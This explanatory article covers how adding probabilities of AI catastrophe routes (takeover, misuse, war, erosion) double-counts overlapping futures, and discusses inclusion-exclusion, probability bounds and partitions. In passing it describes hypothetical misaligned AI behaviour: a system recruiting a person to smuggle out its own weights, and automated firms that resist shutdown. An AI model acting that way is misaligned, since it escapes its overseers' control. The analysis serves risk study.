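# Double counting when the probabilities of different routes to AI catastrophe are added

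## What does it mean to count one AI catastrophe twice?

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually describe several ways it could lead to disaster, and some estimate a probability for each. Adding these probabilities gives a correct overall figure only if no possible future fits more than one of the descriptions. Suppose criminals deploy an AI system, and the system then turns against them and everyone else. That future belongs under both "misuse" and "takeover", so adding the probabilities of the two counts it twice.

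A *route* is a described way that AI leads to catastrophe. Authors disagree about what qualifies as a catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define it as an event, or a set of related events, that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. Others reserve the word for human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The worked example below uses the 100-million threshold.

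The lists differ as well. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) surveys lists with two, three and four entries, some sorted by who is at fault and others by how fast the harm arrives. Four routes cover most of the ground:

- Takeover by a misaligned system, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. If such systems outperform people at strategy and at most valuable work, they could take control of the future and steer it somewhere humans would not choose.
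- Misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause the harm. A terrorist group might design a pathogen with its help, or a small faction might use it to seize power over everyone else.
- War that AI sets off or makes far more destructive. A state might attack a rival to stop it from building a decisive AI advantage, or automated systems might misread a crisis and escalate it.
- Gradual erosion, a slow loss of human control or of working institutions as decisions pass to AI systems. Each step may look reasonable, and the damage shows only when people can no longer change course or society can no longer absorb a shock.

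### The argument from many routes

Most early discussion of AI catastrophe followed a single story, which Sotala (2018) described in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*. In that story, a research group builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across all cognitive work), and the system becomes superintelligent, escapes its creators and takes over the world. In the chapter that the post announced, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala argued that there are several different routes, any one of which could lead to disaster. A disjunctive claim is one whose parts are joined by "or".

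Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a recent version, which they call the "many risks argument". They list five routes: takeover by misaligned AGI, misuse of AGI that obeys its owners, preventive war, and two forms of erosion (collapse after accumulated disruptions and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems). They argue that the five rest on substantially different assumptions, so a reader who rejects one has little reason to reject the others. A technical fix for misalignment would remove only the first. They conclude that AGI development is more likely to end in catastrophe because there are several such risks.

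In its simplest form, the many-routes argument is that AI could go catastrophically wrong in many ways, and any one of them is enough, so the total risk is high.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* points out that when any one of several conditions would bring about a disaster, the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable condition. How much more probable it is depends on how many futures the routes to disaster have in common. Anyone who adds the routes' probabilities assumes, usually without saying so, that no future includes more than one route. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion doesn't need this assumption, because they claim only that extra routes raise the risk.

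### A thousand futures

Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures (the numbers are invented). A misaligned system takes over in 100 of them, catastrophic misuse occurs in 60, a catastrophic war in 50 and catastrophic erosion in 40. These counts add up to 250, which looks like a 25% chance of catastrophe.

But 30 of the futures contain both misuse and a misaligned takeover, and 20 contain both war and erosion. Sort the futures by everything that happens in them, and the catastrophes fall into six distinct cases:

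| What happens | Futures | Labels on each | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover only | 70 | 1 | 70 |
| Misuse only | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Misuse and misaligned takeover | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| War only | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Erosion only | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| War and erosion | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| All catastrophes | 200 | | 250 |

The other 800 futures contain no catastrophe. So the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and the simple sum overstates it by a quarter.

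The *overlap* is the set of futures that fit the description of two or more routes, here 50 of them. The *total probability* is the chance that at least one route ends in catastrophe, with each future counted once. If $R_1$ to $R_4$ stand for the sets of futures in which each route ends in catastrophe, the total is the probability of their union:

$$P(R_1 \cup R_2 \cup R_3 \cup R_4).$$

The simple sum, $P(R_1) + P(R_2) + P(R_3) + P(R_4)$, counts each future once for every label it has. A future with two labels is therefore counted one time too many, and a future with three would be counted two times too many. Inclusion-exclusion, the standard formula for the union, removes the excess. The simple sum equals the total only when no possible future has more than one label. In the example, no future has both the takeover and war labels, so 100 and 50 do make 150. Some real pairs may not overlap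 either. Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) remark in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that some of the catastrophes they outline are mutually incompatible.

Several researchers who list routes to AI catastrophe warn that their entries overlap. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) divide the danger into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and say these areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same point about misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competitive pressure in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They do not estimate the total, and say that combining the routes into one number would require accounting explicitly for overlap and dependence.

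These lists are mostly not designed for adding probabilities. Shah and colleagues group dangers by the kind of countermeasure each calls for, and when a scenario falls into two areas, they recommend countermeasures from both. Overlap is harmless for that purpose, but if someone assigns a probability to each area and adds them, the scenarios in the overlap are counted twice.

### How one future comes to carry two labels

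A single event can involve both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned AI system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Misuse depends on what the human intends and misalignment on what the system pursues, so both can occur at once. If that escape ended in a takeover, an estimate for misuse and an estimate for misalignment would each correctly include it, but adding the two estimates would count its probability twice.

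Double counting also occurs when two sources define their categories differently. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* uses "misuse" for any AI catastrophe that stems from human decisions, including AI-driven war. The 2019 expert survey by Clarke and colleagues, on which Martin builds, lists war and misuse separately. Adding a misuse figure based on Martin's definition to a war figure from the survey would therefore count every AI-driven war twice.

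A different kind of overlap arises when one route causes another. Suppose two nuclear powers hand more and more of their early warning and crisis planning to automated systems. Their officials gradually lose the practice of judging an alarm for themselves, and the diplomatic channels between them fall out of use. Then the systems misread a naval accident, and a nuclear exchange follows within an hour. Someone estimating the probability of catastrophe through erosion would include this future, and so would someone estimating the probability of catastrophe through war, so adding their estimates would count the same catastrophe twice.

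Chains of this type are central to some accounts of the danger. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes an "accumulative" path on which smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until some triggering event brings irreversible collapse. Martin likewise describes "decay" as something that leaves society more vulnerable to other risks. On either account, much of the harm that erosion does may arrive in the form of a war or an attack, and that harm is already in the figures for war and misuse. (Which of the two names such a catastrophe should bear is a separate problem, and needs a rule.)

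Two separate catastrophes can also occur in the same future. Suppose a group uses AI to design a pathogen that kills 200 million people. The survivors recover and continue building more powerful systems, and thirty years later a misaligned one takes over. Neither event caused the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow for such futures when they stress that the risks are not "one-shot". The first AGI might be safe and a later one misaligned, and a society might prevent misuse for decades before it fails once. An estimate of total deaths should include both disasters, but an estimate of the probability that AI leads to any catastrophe should count this future only once, because the first disaster is enough to include it. A second catastrophe is possible if the definition requires 100 million deaths, but not if it requires extinction.

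The simplest form is the nested outcome, where one entry on the list is part of another. Suppose most people die in 50 of the 100 takeover futures. A list might then read "AI takeover, 10%; most of humanity dies in an AI takeover, 5%". Both numbers are correct, but adding them to get 15% counts those 50 futures twice, because the first entry already includes them. The mistake is easy to spot when the two lines are side by side, but harder when the figures come from different documents or the headings sound like alternatives. Sienicki and Sienicki use three endpoints that sound like different fates: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment. But a humanity that has died out has also lost its influence over the future, so they say that the endpoints may overlap and define the overall event as the union of the three.

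How often a future would fit several labels is a matter of judgement. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026) lists "non-mutually-exclusive" scenarios, including misuse, loss of control and concentration of power. The last is what he calls the "hot mess", in which many factors combine and no single event or cause explains the outcome. He guesses that if AGI turns out badly, it will happen this way, though he gives no detailed argument for this alongside the list. If he is right, adding separate figures for each route would produce errors in both directions. A messy future that fits three of the descriptions would be counted three times, and one in which no single factor was bad enough to qualify would not be counted at all.

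### Routes that become more likely together

Overlap between routes is easy to confuse with dependence. Two routes overlap when the same possible future counts as an example of both. Routes are dependent if, for example, a shared cause makes both more likely, which can happen even if no possible future includes both.

An AI arms race could plausibly make both takeover and war more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing raises many kinds of catastrophic risk because it trades caution for speed. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 futures contain such a race, and that these include 80 of the 100 takeovers and 40 of the 50 wars. Learning that a race had begun would then raise the chance of takeover from 10% to 16% and the chance of war from 5% to 8%. But no future contains both, so adding the 100 takeovers and 50 wars still gives the exact number of futures with either one, 150.

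A more common mistake is the opposite one, adding probabilities because the risks are called independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the risks on their list "independent", by which they chiefly mean that the reasons for believing in one route differ from the reasons for believing in another. In probability theory, two events are independent when one happening doesn't change the chance of the other, so independent events can still happen together. If takeover and misuse were independent in this sense, with chances of 10% and 6%, both would happen in 6 futures out of 1,000. Adding their chances would give 160 catastrophic futures, but the true count would be 154. The table has 30 shared futures, five times as many as independence would give.

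Reducing the risk from one route can also increase the risk from another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI (making it act as intended) plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI system that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a user who wants something terrible. Suppose such a technique moves 20 futures from "misaligned takeover only" to "misuse only". The number of futures with a takeover falls from 100 to 80, and the number with misuse rises from 60 to 80. The sum across routes is still 250, the number of catastrophes is still 200, and the same 50 futures are still counted twice.

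## How far can a simple sum overstate the total?

Of the 1,000 futures, 50 have two labels, so subtracting 50 from the simple sum of 250 gives the true count of 200. The same correction gives the wrong count if any futures have three labels.

### Counting with two routes, then three

Takeover happens in 100 futures and misuse in 60, and they share 30, so at least one of them happens in 100 + 60 − 30 = 130. For any two routes $A$ and $B$,

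$$P(A \cup B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \cap B),$$

where $A \cap B$ is the set of futures in which both happen. If one route lies wholly inside the other, the subtraction removes the smaller one altogether. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), a manual on calculating the chance that a complex system fails, has an example with a die. The chance of throwing a 2 is 1/6 and the chance of throwing an even number is 1/2. Every 2 is an even number, so the chance of one or the other is 1/6 + 1/2 − 1/6, which is 1/2.

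Suppose 10 of the 30 futures with both misuse and a misaligned takeover also contained a war. If the number of wars stayed at 50, then 10 futures that contained only a war in the original example would now contain no catastrophe. The true count would fall from 200 to 190, while the simple sum would stay at 250.

Four pairs of routes now overlap. Takeover and misuse share 30 futures, war and erosion share 20, takeover and war share 10, and misuse and war share 10. The overlaps add up to 70, and subtracting them from the simple sum of 250 leaves 180, which is 10 too few. The missing futures are the 10 with three labels. The simple sum counts each of them three times, but subtracting the overlaps also removes each three times, because each belongs to three pairs. Adding these 10 back gives the correct total, 250 − 70 + 10 = 190.

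For three routes the formula is therefore

$$P(A \cup B \cup C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) - P(A \cap B) - P(A \cap C) - P(B \cap C) + P(A \cap B \cap C).$$

With more routes the signs keep alternating: subtract the pairs, add the triples, subtract the quadruples, and so on. This is inclusion-exclusion. It works because every catastrophic future ends up counted exactly once, however many labels it has:

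| Labels on a future | Times in the sum | Subtracted with the pairs | Added with the triples | Subtracted with the quadruple | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The sum overstates the total by a factor equal to the average number of route labels on a catastrophic future. This factor is 250/200, or 1.25, in the original example and about 1.32 in the altered one. With four routes it can't exceed 4, and it reaches 4 only if all four always happen together.

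### What the single figures imply when the overlaps are unknown

Usually nobody has estimated the overlaps. The separate probabilities still limit the total:

$$\max_i P(R_i) \;\le\; P(R_1 \cup \dots \cup R_n) \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_i P(R_i)\Big).$$

The total probability of catastrophe from any of the routes is at least the probability of the most likely route and at most the sum of all their probabilities. The sum can't be too low because adding the probabilities counts each catastrophic future at least once, and possibly more than once. The upper limit is Boole's inequality, and the two limits together are called the Fréchet (or Boole–Fréchet) inequalities.

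In the example, the total must lie between 10% and 25%. It would be 10% if every misuse, war and erosion catastrophe fell within the 100 takeover futures, and 25% if no future contained more than one kind of catastrophe. Both cases fit the four separate figures, so no calculation can narrow the range without further information about how the routes overlap.

Knowing the size of even one overlap can narrow the range considerably. Suppose someone knows only that takeover and misuse share 30 futures. They can merge those two into a single route with 130 futures and apply the limits again. The total must now lie between 130 and 130 + 50 + 40 = 220, so the range shrinks from 10–25% to 13–22%. It therefore makes sense to start by estimating the overlap that seems largest.

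Each overlap also has limits. Two routes can't share more futures than the less likely one has, so takeover and misuse share at most 60 futures. Two routes must overlap only if their probabilities add up to more than 100%. If someone gives one route 70% and another 60%, both must occur in at least 30% of futures, so that person can't consistently describe the routes as mutually exclusive.

Stopping inclusion-exclusion partway also gives a bound on the total, by what are called the Bonferroni inequalities. The sum of the single routes is either exact or too high. Subtracting the overlap of every pair gives a figure that is either exact or too low, and adding back the triple overlaps gives one that is either exact or too high. This alternation continues until the last term gives the exact total. In the altered example, the successive figures are 250, 180 and 190, and the third is exact because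 no future has four labels. Someone who had estimated all the pairs but not the triple could say that the total was between 18% and 25%.

Later limits aren't always tighter. Suppose four routes all happen in the same 100 futures and nowhere else. The sum is 400. There are six pairs, each with 100 futures, so subtracting them gives 400 − 600 = −200. Adding back the four triples gives 200, and subtracting the overlap of all four routes gives 100, the true count. A lower limit of −200 is useless, while the count for the largest single route would have been exact. When routes overlap heavily, subtracting the pairs and stopping there can produce a worse estimate than the uncorrected sum.

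### What the independence formula assumes

A popular alternative is to multiply together the chances of avoiding each route and subtract the product from one:

$$1 - (1 - P(R_1))(1 - P(R_2)) \cdots (1 - P(R_n)).$$

For the example this gives 1 − 0.90 × 0.94 × 0.95 × 0.96, or 22.8%. The result is correct if the routes are independent. The formula assumes they are, so it sets the overlap of every pair at the product of the two probabilities. It's easy to mistake the formula for a general correction for double counting, because its result never exceeds 100% and is lower than the simple sum.

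In the example those products are badly off, and not only for takeover and misuse. War and erosion would share 2 futures in 1,000, when they actually share 20. Takeover and war would share 5, although they share none in the original example. Some of these errors cancel out, and the formula removes about 22 of the 50 surplus counts. Its answer of 22.8% is closer to the true 20% than the sum was, but only because of the numbers in this example. If no routes overlapped, the formula's answer would be too low.

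Engineers use the same formula in fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a system's failure back to failures of its parts. A "minimal cut set" is a combination of part failures that is just enough to bring the whole system down. A system usually has several, much as a list of AI dangers has several routes. In *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, Lundteigen and Rausand give the product formula for independent cut sets but warn that cut sets normally aren't independent, because the same part may belong to several of them. They therefore present the result as an upper bound. For AI, the result isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound. Routes may share causes, which tends to push the true total below the formula's answer, but some routes may also be incompatible, which pushes it above.

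A shared cause can add little to the overlap between two risks. In the earlier example, half of the futures contain an arms race. With a race, the chance of takeover is 16% and the chance of war is 8%; without one, they are 4% and 2%. If the race is the only link between takeover and war, they are independent once it is known whether a race occurs. Both would then happen in 500 × 0.16 × 0.08 = 6.4 futures with a race and 500 × 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.4 without, or 6.8 in all, compared with 5 under full independence. The combined total would therefore be about 143 futures instead of 145, even though the race quadruples both risks. The overlaps of 20 and 30 in the main example are far larger than a common cause of this strength would produce. They would need a more direct link, such as erosion that leads to war or a single event that involves both misuse and misalignment.

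### When small probabilities make adding safe

If the routes are independent, the error grows with their probabilities. The blogger jefftk, in *Shortcuts With Chained Probabilities*, considers two independent tries, each with probability $p$ of success. The chance of at least one success is $2p - p^2$, so doubling $p$ overstates it by $p^2$. The error is large for a coin toss, where doubling 1/2 would make at least one tails certain in two tosses, but negligible for a one-in-a-million risk of death.

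The next table applies this to three lists of routes. The middle row is the main example.

| Probabilities of the routes | Largest single route | Total if independent | Simple sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five routes at 1% each | 1% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 10%, 6%, 5% and 4% | 10% | 22.8% | 25% |
| 40%, 35% and 30% | 40% | 72.7% | 105% |

The sum in the last row exceeds 100%, so the mistake is easy to see. If the three figures were 35%, 30% and 25%, the sum would be 90%, which looks possible, but the total would be only about 66% if the routes were independent.

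The *Fault Tree Handbook* calls the plain sum the "rare event approximation" and states that it comes within about ten percent of the true probability when each event has a probability below 0.1. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes the older manual as the leading technical source on fault tree analysis, which gives the rule some authority. But the rule is less reliable for long lists. Ten independent events at 9% each add up to 90%, while the chance of at least one is 61%. The size of the sum is a safer test, because for independent routes a sum of up to about 20% overstates the total by roughly a tenth at most.

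In an online exchange about a paper by Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, Elga agreed that adding extinction risks together is only slightly inaccurate when all of them are very close to zero, and noted that the philosopher Toby Ord had made the point in *The Precipice*. A commenter, Vasco, replied that the risks needn't be so close to zero, and that 10% was low enough. For two independent risks of 10%, the sum is 20% and the true figure is 19%, which supports him.

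All of this assumes that the routes are independent, or nearly so. If five routes at 1% each describe the same futures, the total is 1% and the sum is five times too high, just as it would be for five coinciding routes at 20%. The ten-percent rule also fails in the main example, where no route has a probability above 10% but the sum overstates the total by a quarter. Small probabilities do guarantee a small error in percentage points. With five routes at 1%, the sum can be at most four points too high.

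This error also matters less when the estimates are rough. As jefftk observes of tiny risks of death, the inaccuracy from adding them is much smaller than the margin of error on the estimates. Something similar could be true for AI. In a caption quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a post by MichaelA, Ord warns that each of his figures for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential could easily be three times higher or lower, so an overstatement of a quarter is modest by comparison. But while uncertainty about a route can move the total either way, double counting always raises it. The handbook describes this error as "conservative", which makes sense for an engineer who wants to be sure a reactor is safe enough but is less reassuring in an argument that a risk is high.

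### Adding only the new futures

There is a way to add probabilities without counting anything twice. Start with the first route, then add only those futures on the second route that the first has not already covered:

$$P(A \cup B) = P(A) + P(\text{not } A) \times P(B \mid \text{not } A).$$

The last term is the chance of $B$ in futures where $A$ does not happen. A third route then adds its chance in futures where neither of the first two happens, and so on. For the original 1,000 futures the calculation runs as follows:

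| Question | Futures left to consider | Chance | Catastrophes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is a misaligned takeover? | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| How likely is misuse, if there is no takeover? | 900 | 3.3% | 30 |
| How likely is war, if there is neither? | 870 | 5.7% | 50 |
| How likely is erosion, if there is none of these? | 820 | 2.4% | 20 |

The total is 200, with nothing to subtract at the end. The questions can come in any order, regardless of which catastrophe would happen first. The total stays the same, but the order changes how much each route adds. Takeover adds 100 futures when its question comes first and 70 when its question comes last, because misuse has already accounted for the other 30.

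It's easy to assume independence again here by putting 6%, the chance of misuse across all futures, in the second row. That would give 154 futures with a takeover or misuse instead of 130. The figures have to come from someone who has considered how likely misuse would be if no takeover happened.

Full inclusion-exclusion needs many more figures, up to $2^n - 1$ probabilities for $n$ routes. Four routes require up to 15: four single probabilities, six pairs, four triples and one quadruple. Five routes, the number on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's list, require up to 31, and ten require up to 1,023. Some of these will be zero because the routes are incompatible, but somebody still has to judge which. Almost nobody asks experts for joint probabilities, and it's doubtful that the answers would be good. A person who struggles to say whether misuse has a 2% or a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe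 has little basis for estimating the chance that misuse, war and takeover would all occur. The conditional method needs only four answers for four routes, although the later questions are awkward.

Either method also requires knowing what each figure already includes, and published figures often leave this unclear. MichaelA examines Ord's estimate of about 1 in 10 that "unaligned artificial intelligence" causes an existential catastrophe within a century, the only figure for AI in Ord's table. It could cover systems that seize power, obey but make catastrophic mistakes, serve a malicious owner, pursue a mistaken idea of human values, or destabilise nuclear strategy as a side effect. Ord's text focuses on the first but mentions misuse and a slow slide into an AI-controlled future as other threats. MichaelA couldn't tell whether the 1 in 10 includes them. If it does, adding a separate estimate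 for misuse would count misuse twice. Otherwise, leaving that estimate out would omit catastrophes caused by misuse alone.

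## How can outcomes be divided so that their probabilities may be added?

Nobody would have to correct for overlap if the categories ruled it out from the start. A *partition* is a division of all possible outcomes into cases of which exactly one must occur. Two conditions have to hold:

- No two cases can both occur.
- Every possible outcome belongs to some case.

Adding probabilities counts some futures more than once if the outcomes overlap, and misses some if the list is incomplete. A list with both faults can still give a believable total. Suppose someone forgets erosion and adds the 100 futures with takeover, the 60 with misuse and the 50 with war, out of the 1,000. The total is 210, which is close to the true 200 only because two errors happen to nearly cancel. It double-counts the 30 futures with both takeover and misuse, and it omits the 20 in which only erosion occurs.

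"No catastrophe" is also a case in the partition, so the probabilities must add up to 100%. An estimator can use this total to check the figures, which isn't possible with a list of routes. If someone puts "no catastrophe" at 80% and their other cases add up to 25%, at least one figure is wrong.

### Four divisions of the same 200 catastrophes

The most thorough method treats every combination of routes as its own case, as the first table of the 1,000 futures did. Four routes make 16 combinations. Six of them contain the futures that end in catastrophe, nine contain no futures, and the combination with no routes contains the other 800. This method preserves all the information, so the figure for misuse can still be found by adding the 30 futures with misuse alone to the 30 that also contain a takeover. But it requires as many estimates as full inclusion-exclusion.

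A shorter list results from ranking the routes and assigning each future to the highest-ranked route it fits. The definitions then need *exclusion clauses*, wording that removes the futures already counted under another route, such as "misuse, except where a misaligned system takes over". Researchers who ran a 2020 survey on AI risk wrote clauses of this kind into their scenarios, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano built up his own estimates in similar layers. Ranking takeover first gives the same figures as adding only the new futures did, and another ranking splits the same total differently:

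| Route | Takeover ranked first, then misuse, war, erosion | Erosion ranked first, then war, misuse, takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 100 | 70 |
| Misuse | 30 | 60 |
| War | 50 | 30 |
| Erosion | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

Neither column shows the full probability of every route. A reader who sees "misuse, 3%" may conclude that misuse matters only half as much as it does. Misuse figures from two authors who ranked their routes differently are also not comparable.

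When two definitions overlap, only one may exclude the other. If "takeover" excludes misuse and "misuse" excludes takeover, the 30 futures that contain both are not counted. If war and erosion also exclude each other, the total falls to 150.

A tree of yes-or-no questions is more flexible, because the questions can differ from branch to branch. The first question divides the 200 catastrophes into 100 in which a misaligned system took over and 100 in which none did. The second asks whether people deliberately used AI to cause harm, and on each branch the answer is yes for 30 futures and no for 70. A third question, asked only of the 70 futures with neither takeover nor misuse, separates 50 in which there was a war from 20 in which there was not. The five end points hold 30, 70, 30, 50 and 20 futures. This tree shows how many futures involve both takeover and misuse but not how many involve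 both war and erosion, so an estimator can spend effort where the overlap matters most. Asking every question on every branch would produce all 16 combinations again, while stopping at the first "yes" would give the ranked list.

The tree works only if each question has a definite answer. "Did people deliberately cause the harm?" has a clear answer for a terrorist attack, but a less clear one when a general orders a limited strike that escalates into a world war.

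Futures can also be divided by how they end, regardless of cause. Suppose that by 2100 everyone is dead in 40 of the 1,000 futures, people are alive but have lost control of their future in 90, and people are alive and in control after a disaster that killed at least 100 million in 70. These again add up to 200. A future with both misuse and a takeover has only one end state, so it is counted once. The division needs a date because humanity could lose control in 2060 and be extinct by 2090. The second description also needs the word "alive" to exclude extinction.

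A division of outcomes can still leave gaps. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) counts humanity as not surviving if people go extinct, nearly go extinct or lose the ability to make meaningful choices. In a published commentary, Vredenburgh points out that this omits a world in which people's lives are, on average, so bad that the outcome is comparable to extinction. Cappelen and colleagues concede the omission but doubt that including such a world would add much, because an AI population that competed for resources hard enough to reduce humans to subsistence would probably have reason to push them below it.

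Dividing outcomes by end state has a practical drawback. A government that knows only that 40 futures end in extinction can't tell whether to spend its money on preventing terrorism, war or misalignment.

### A taxonomy built as a tree

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) use a tree of questions to classify the ways AI could harm society. They borrow from fault trees the principle that if the answers to each question cover every possibility, the end points must too. They start with cases where AI technology has caused harm "at a societal scale", which can be less severe than catastrophe. They then ask five questions, mostly about what the technology's creators expected and intended.

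| Question | Answer that settles the type | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Is a unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | No | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | No | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | No | 3. Worse than expected |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | No | 4. Willful indifference |
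| Are they primarily state actors? | No | 5. Criminal weaponization |
| | Yes | 6. State weaponization |

Some cases are mixed, such as when criminals deploy an AI system that then turns against everyone. If the criminals built it themselves to do harm, the case is Type 5. If they stole it from a company that had expected great benefits and little danger, it's Type 3. If the company had expected a substantial risk and released the system anyway, it's Type 4. Each version falls under exactly one type, so the probabilities of the six types could be added. But the builder's state of mind determines the type, whether or not the system later takes over.

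One of Critch and Russell's stories would fit three of the four routes. Companies automate their management, then most of their work, until a group of them can supply one another with everything they need without humans. Their objectives turn out to conflict with human survival, but by then people depend on them too heavily to shut them down. In the worst case, people fight the companies or die out. The story involves gradual erosion, misaligned systems and possibly a war, but it belongs only to Type 1 because no single group created the problem.

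The names of the types are less reliable than the questions for classifying outcomes. "Criminal weaponization" sounds as if it covers all misuse by criminals, and Critch and Russell illustrate it with a delivery-drone algorithm that someone adapts for carrying explosives. But the algorithm's creators intended no harm, so under the questions this case belongs to an earlier type, unless whoever adapts a system counts as its creator. Critch and Russell list the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype under Type 2. Their example of a leaked collection of machine-written hate speech is also Type 2, although the people who spread it mean to cause harm. Adding the probabilities of Types 5 and 6 would therefore not give the probability of misuse.

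"Willful indifference" has a similar problem. Critch and Russell mention a public statement in which AI executives called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. If one of those executives' companies expected its product to pose a substantial risk, and the product later caused a disaster nobody intended, the questions would lead to Type 4 no matter how hard the company had worked on safety.

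None of this makes the tree a faulty partition. Critch and Russell chose questions about accountability to show where policy could help, and they did not assign probabilities to the types. They also note that a division can cover every case and still be useless, such as sorting harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month.

### A slow decline that ends suddenly

Two categories with opposite-sounding names may still overlap or leave some outcomes out. Kasirzadeh contrasts the accumulative path, on which disruptions build up, with decisive risk, the risk that superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

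The event that triggers an accumulative collapse may itself be abrupt and large. In Kasirzadeh's main example, set in 2040, years of manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic upheaval have undermined trust and institutions. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The attack's speed makes this catastrophe look decisive, but the long decline made the attack fatal. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's view that a true existential catastrophe must be the decisive moment of human history. If Ord is right, every accumulative catastrophe contains a decisive moment, and suddenness can't separate accumulative catastrophes from decisive ones.

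Under Kasirzadeh's fuller account, the 2040 collapse counts only as an accumulative risk, because it starts from many AI systems, spreads through particular sectors and builds up as the disruptions interact. A decisive catastrophe would instead start from one superintelligent system, reach every part of society and accelerate in a single direction.

Other cases have both decisive and accumulative features. Cappelen and colleagues describe AI systems that slowly accumulate power and then destroy humanity all at once, which they call accumulative. But if a single superintelligence with worldwide reach carried out the destruction, the source and reach of the catastrophe would both suggest that it was decisive. Vredenburgh instead treats a risk as decisive when people acting together have central control over the means of destruction, and gives nuclear war as an example. A nuclear exchange that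 follows decades of eroded judgement would then be both decisive, because of who controls the weapons, and accumulative, because of how the danger arose.

Adding the two probabilities would require a rule for such cases. One possible rule is to count a future as decisive if the final event would have been a catastrophe even for a society that hadn't already been weakened, and as accumulative otherwise. Kasirzadeh also allows that there may be other pathways to existential catastrophe, so the two types may not cover everything. Her purpose was to show that everyday harms from AI can build up into an existential one, which doesn't require the types to be mutually exclusive or to cover every case.

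### Dividing the ways of surviving

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne avoid sorting catastrophes altogether. They divide up the ways in which humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years, and treat destruction as whatever remains. They describe four "survival stories":

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
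- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable the systems that have that goal.

These stories can overlap, since humanity might ban a line of research that would have failed anyway. Cappelen and colleagues use an analogy to explain why this does no harm. Suppose either of two companies might rescue a castaway. If both send a boat, it doesn't matter which company gets the credit. Anyone estimating the castaway's chances needs to know how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first doesn't.

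They apply this reasoning to all four stories. Write $T$, $C$, $A$ and $O$ for the success of each story, in the order listed, and put a bar over the letter for its failure. The probability that humanity doesn't survive, which they call P(doom), is

$$P(\text{doom}) = P(\bar T) \times P(\bar C \mid \bar T) \times P(\bar A \mid \bar T, \bar C) \times P(\bar O \mid \bar T, \bar C, \bar A).$$

Each factor is the chance that a story fails, given that all the earlier ones have failed. The formula therefore doesn't assume that the stories are independent. (In the caption to their table of results, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances of success by mistake, but their calculations follow the formula above.)

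One of these calculations is for an imaginary "alignment fan", who thinks alignment is the most likely story to succeed. Applied to a new set of 1,000 futures, the figures work out as follows:

| Survival story | Chance of success if the earlier ones failed | Futures saved | Futures still in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 100 | 900 |
| Cultural plateau | 20% | 180 | 720 |
| Alignment | 50% | 360 | 360 |
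| Oversight | 40% | 144 | 216 |

P(doom) is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. This is in effect a ranked list with exclusion clauses, but of ways to survive instead of ways to reach catastrophe. A future counts under alignment only if neither plateau has already prevented catastrophe in it.

The estimated risk depends heavily on the probability given to each story. A pessimist who gives each story a 10% chance gets a risk of about 66%, someone who gives each 50% gets 6.25%, and an optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues argue that every story faces serious obstacles, so the optimist's figures are unreasonable and the risk is probably at least 5%. That conclusion rests on their judgement of the obstacles, because the formula is consistent with all three results.

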